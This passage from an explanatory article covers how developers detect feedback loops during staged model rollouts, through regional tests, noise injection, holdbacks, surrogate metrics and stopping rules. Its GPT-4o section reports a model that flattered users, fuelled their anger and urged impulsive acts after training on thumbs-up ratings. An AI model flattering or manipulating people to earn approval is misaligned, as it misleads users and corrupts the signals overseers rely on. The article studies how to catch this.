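A developer can instead give the new model to whole regions or groups of similar users. If people in a region mostly watch the same things, most of the data that shape their recommendations come from people with the same model. A regional release also captures some effects that pass between people, since friends often live in the same country. A publisher whose readers are all in one country also has a reason to adapt when everyone there gets the new ranking, as political parties did after Facebook's 2018 change.

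Testing by region reduces precision. If a test covers a million users in 20 equal regions, and differences between regions account for just 1% of the variation in viewing time, the test is about as precise as one with 2,000 independent users.

In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, with 100 users and 1,000 items, grouping similar users reduced the bias less than separate data did, at least in their main setting. The most effective design in that setting also divided the catalogue, so each group of users saw only its own half of the items. But grouping did not create a new bias in the opposite direction, because it removes neither data nor items. Grouping depends on how well the groups are separated, and the country test leaked because people in different countries watch some of the same content.

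### Comparing several rollout shares

The data a staged rollout already produces can also be used to check whether one user's treatment affects other users. If it doesn't, the difference between the treated and untreated groups should be about the same when 10% of users are treated as when 25% are. In a LinkedIn test that improved the information advertisers use to target members, the difference shrank as the treated share grew. At first, advertisers could find the few members with improved profiles more easily and showed them more ads. As more members got improved profiles, those members competed for advertising budgets that hardly grew.

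Han and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal test:

1. Pair each user who had the new feature at both stages with a similar user who had it at neither.
2. Calculate the difference between the two at each stage.
3. Swap the stages at random within pairs, many times.
4. If the real differences change between stages more than nearly all of the shuffled ones do, flag interference.

LinkedIn runs the test after the 25% stage. It uses the results to decide which features most need a slower, more accurate experiment that splits the advertising market in half. The test doesn't require a theory of how the interference works, but it assumes that a feature's effect on a given user stays the same over time. If users slowly get used to a feature, the test could mistake that change for interference.

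With a theory, the stages can also give an estimate of the gain. Return to the case where the old model stays unchanged, and suppose the effect is 10.5 minutes at a 10% share and 13.3 minutes at 50%. The direct effect is the same at both stages, so

10.5 × (1 − 0.1g) = 13.3 × (1 − 0.5g)

which gives g = 0.5, a direct effect of about 10 minutes and a forecast of 20 minutes after full release. If the second measurement is off by one minute either way, the forecast is 16 or 26 minutes. Each stage also has to last for enough retrainings for the effect to settle.

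When both models learn from the pooled data, the difference between them does not change with the share, so neither calculation works. The effect appears instead in average viewing across all users. In the earlier example, this average rises by 10 minutes at a 50% share and by 2 minutes at 10%. Dividing either rise by its share gives 20 minutes, the effect of a full release. Viewing also changes for other reasons, so to measure the rise, the developer needs to compare it with a region whose model does not learn from the pooled data.

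Li and colleagues use the total in a simple warning rule. If giving more users to the apparent winner lowers the average result across all users, the winner may be relying on the other algorithm's data. In the example of the two videos, the average must eventually fall as the greedy algorithm's share of users grows, but the proof does not establish at what share this happens. The warning could come late, since a small group of careful trials by the other algorithm may provide enough data to keep the greedy algorithm's results high.

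The right formula for the interference is often unknown. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, suggest fitting several candidate formulas to all but one stage of the rollout and keeping the one that best predicts the stage left out. This can rule out a poor formula, but if the rollout has only reached 50%, it cannot confirm that the best one holds at 100%.

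### Adding noise to predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to measure a feedback loop without dividing users into groups. The system adds a small random number to each prediction before using it, and the developer checks whether that number influences the next prediction for the same case. Because the number is random, it can affect the next prediction only through the loop.

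Suppose a search engine predicts how newsworthy each web page is and features the highest-scoring pages. Featured pages get more clicks, and clicks raise the next prediction. If pages that received an extra 0.1 by chance score 0.05 higher the next day, half of the change has come back, and the gain is 0.5. In practice, the developer fits a line through all the cases and takes its slope as the estimate. Its standard error is approximately

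s/(σ·√n)

where s is the natural spread of the next predictions, σ is the spread of the noise and n is the number of cases. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the standard error is 0.03. An estimated gain of 0.85 then has a margin of error of 0.06, and the total effect lies between about 5 and 11 times the direct one. The developer can do better by first using today's prediction to forecast tomorrow's. If that explains 90% of the variation, the margin falls to 0.02 and the range narrows to between 6 and 8.

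The method's main advantage is that the developer does not need to know how the feedback travels. It can run continuously as an early warning while engineers connect one model to others, the purpose it was first proposed for. However, the published trial used artificial feedback, not a real loop in a live system. Wager and colleagues added the feedback to about 50,000 historical records from a search engine and recovered its approximate shape.

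The method treats the model as fixed, so it measures feedback through the model's inputs, such as recent clicks, but not through retraining. It also misses any effect that moves all cases together, because the noise averages out across them. Small noise reveals only the response to small changes, unless it pushes a case over a threshold.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, by Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, describes a bolder test that replaces some predictions entirely. It divides cases into groups by their features, assigns each group a fixed prediction regardless of the truth, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it gets a particular prediction, the predictions are probably causing the change. In simulations, longer intervals made feedback loops easier to detect, and false alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs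 without a loop. The test has to happen before the system stabilizes, because afterwards there is no change left to detect. It also gives some cases deliberately wrong predictions, which may be tolerable for music but is hard to justify for loans or medical care.

### Effects that take months

Advertising is the best-known example of a slow loop. If a search engine shows 10% more ads, revenue may rise by 10% at first. But if people gradually learn to ignore ads and click on 12% fewer of those they see, revenue ends up at 1.10 × 0.88 of its original level, a loss of about 3%. A two-week test would end before most of this learning happened, so the change would look profitable.

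Google's search advertising team called this learning "ads blindness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes efforts to measure and predict it and the opposite effect, in which people become more willing to click. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, reports that showing fewer ads earned Google less in the short run but more in the long run, and that the company cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%.

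A developer can separate what users have learned from the direct effect by treating two groups differently for some weeks and then treating them identically. Suppose one group sees extra ads for two months, and then both groups see the same ads. If the first group now clicks on 2.7% of them and the second on 3.0%, the first group has learned to click 10% less often. A developer can also give the new version to a fresh group each day and compare that group with people who have had it for months.

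A holdback keeps a small group on the old version after launch so that the comparison can continue. Facebook has long kept a group of users out of all its experiments to measure the experiments' combined effect. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used this group for a nine-year study of advertising, an experiment the researchers say they "stumbled upon".

Pooled data can hide feedback effects in a holdback, just as it can in a small test. If 99% of users have the new model and the old one retrains on everyone's data, both groups drift together and the difference between them reflects only the direct effect, however long the developer waits. The holdback needs a model that is retrained only on its own users' data or not retrained at all. But a frozen model lacks data on new videos and current events, which makes the new model look better than it is.

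### Surrogate outcomes

Most developers don't want to wait a year for a result. They can use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for the later one. Suppose past records show that each additional visit in a user's first two weeks is associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of still using the product a year later. If a new chatbot adds half a visit per user on average in those two weeks, the forecast is a 1-point increase in that chance.

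The forecast relies on a strong assumption. Among people with the same early measure S, the average long-term outcome Y must be the same under both models:

E[Y | S, new model] = E[Y | S, old model]

The early measure can stand in for the long-term outcome only if the new model affects that outcome solely through the measure, and if the relationship between the two in the old records still holds. A chatbot that gets extra visits by solving problems might meet these conditions, but one that gets them by flattering people might not, because they could later regret taking its advice and leave.

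Early data can't prove that the assumption holds for a new model. A developer can test it on past launches with known one-year results, and can combine several early measures, such as visits, complaints and experts' ratings of answers, so that together they miss fewer effects. But feedback loops make the assumption especially doubtful, because they change the relationship between early and later behaviour.

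### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, shows how a favourable early measure can mislead. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and feedback, and a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

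The checks before launch gave conflicting results. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable test results, and decided to launch the model.

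OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. A model that learns to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. Adding more users would have made the result more precise, but not a better measure of answer quality. The rollout also went from a small test to everyone in about a day, which left little time to learn anything from releasing to 5% or 25% of users.

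The episode is evidence about one link of the loop, the effect of users' ratings on the model's behaviour. The model was in general use for only a few days, too short for flattered users' ratings to train a later version. OpenAI acknowledged the slower part of the problem in its first account, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

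### What laboratories changed

In May 2025, OpenAI said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only indirect and the A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try models early in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models for sycophancy and other behaviours. By 2026, OpenAI was also testing unreleased models by replaying recent conversations, which can catch some problems before release.

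These changes mostly concern how a model behaves on the day of its release. OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but measuring that requires either a long wait or a short-term metric that predicts it. The company did not announce separate training data for test groups or long-running holdbacks, the two measures that would do most to reveal a slow feedback loop.

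Rules for the most dangerous capabilities have developed separately. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that connects its safety practices to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* reports that US officials later asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with approval for each customer. Restricting access can limit misuse, but it is a poor test of feedback effects because trusted partners are not a random sample of users and have no comparison group.

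### GPT-2 and releases that cannot be undone

Laboratories staged releases to limit misuse well before ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model with 1.5 billion parameters in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

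OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each with a larger model that anyone could download. This gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions and to work on detecting generated text. It gave weaker evidence about the next stage, since people who found a small model useless for spam might have found a larger one useful. OpenAI also could not withdraw a version once people had copies of the weights, whereas a company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off.

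Switching a model off does not undo all its effects. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o could not reverse anything people had already done on the new version's advice that weekend. Accounts that people followed under X's algorithm stayed in their feeds when the algorithm was off, and text that a model has written can stay on the web. Hsu and colleagues give an example from YouTube Music, where new users choose their favourite artists only once, so someone who gets a bad experimental version cannot repeat their first visit with a better one.

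Such effects are a reason to start with smaller shares and hold each one for longer. They are also a reason to screen designs first with simulations and replayed conversations, so that those with obvious problems never reach anyone.

### Stopping rules set in advance

A staged rollout protects users only if the developer is willing to stop it, and stopping is harder once a launch date is public and early ratings look good. A rule written beforehand reduces the temptation to dismiss bad results. It has to specify the measures, the limit for each, the minimum length of every stage, who can halt the release, and what to do when the measures disagree. OpenAI made the wrong decision on GPT-4o when its measures disagreed.

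The size of a stage limits how low a rate of harm it can rule out. If 10,000 people use a model and none suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Among 500 million users, that would be 150,000 people. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the developer would need about three million users without a single case, and would have to be able to recognise any case that occurred.

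Frequent checking raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer looks at the accumulating data ten times, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on a single look has about a 19% chance of at least one. A simple correction is to require stronger evidence at each look, such as a 0.5% threshold for ten looks. This correction makes sense for declaring a new model better, but a developer deciding whether to stop a rollout may prefer to accept more false alarms, since a needless pause of a few days usually does less damage than a harm that spreads to everyone.

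The minimum length of a stage should depend on how quickly the feedback loop builds up. With weekly retraining, a two-week stage covers only two rounds, but a loop with a gain of 0.9 takes about five months to show most of its effect, even with separate training data. Few companies would hold a product at 10% for that long. A practical compromise is to widen the release but keep one region and one holdback group on separately trained old models, and to commit to rolling back if the gap between them and everyone else passes a stated limit.
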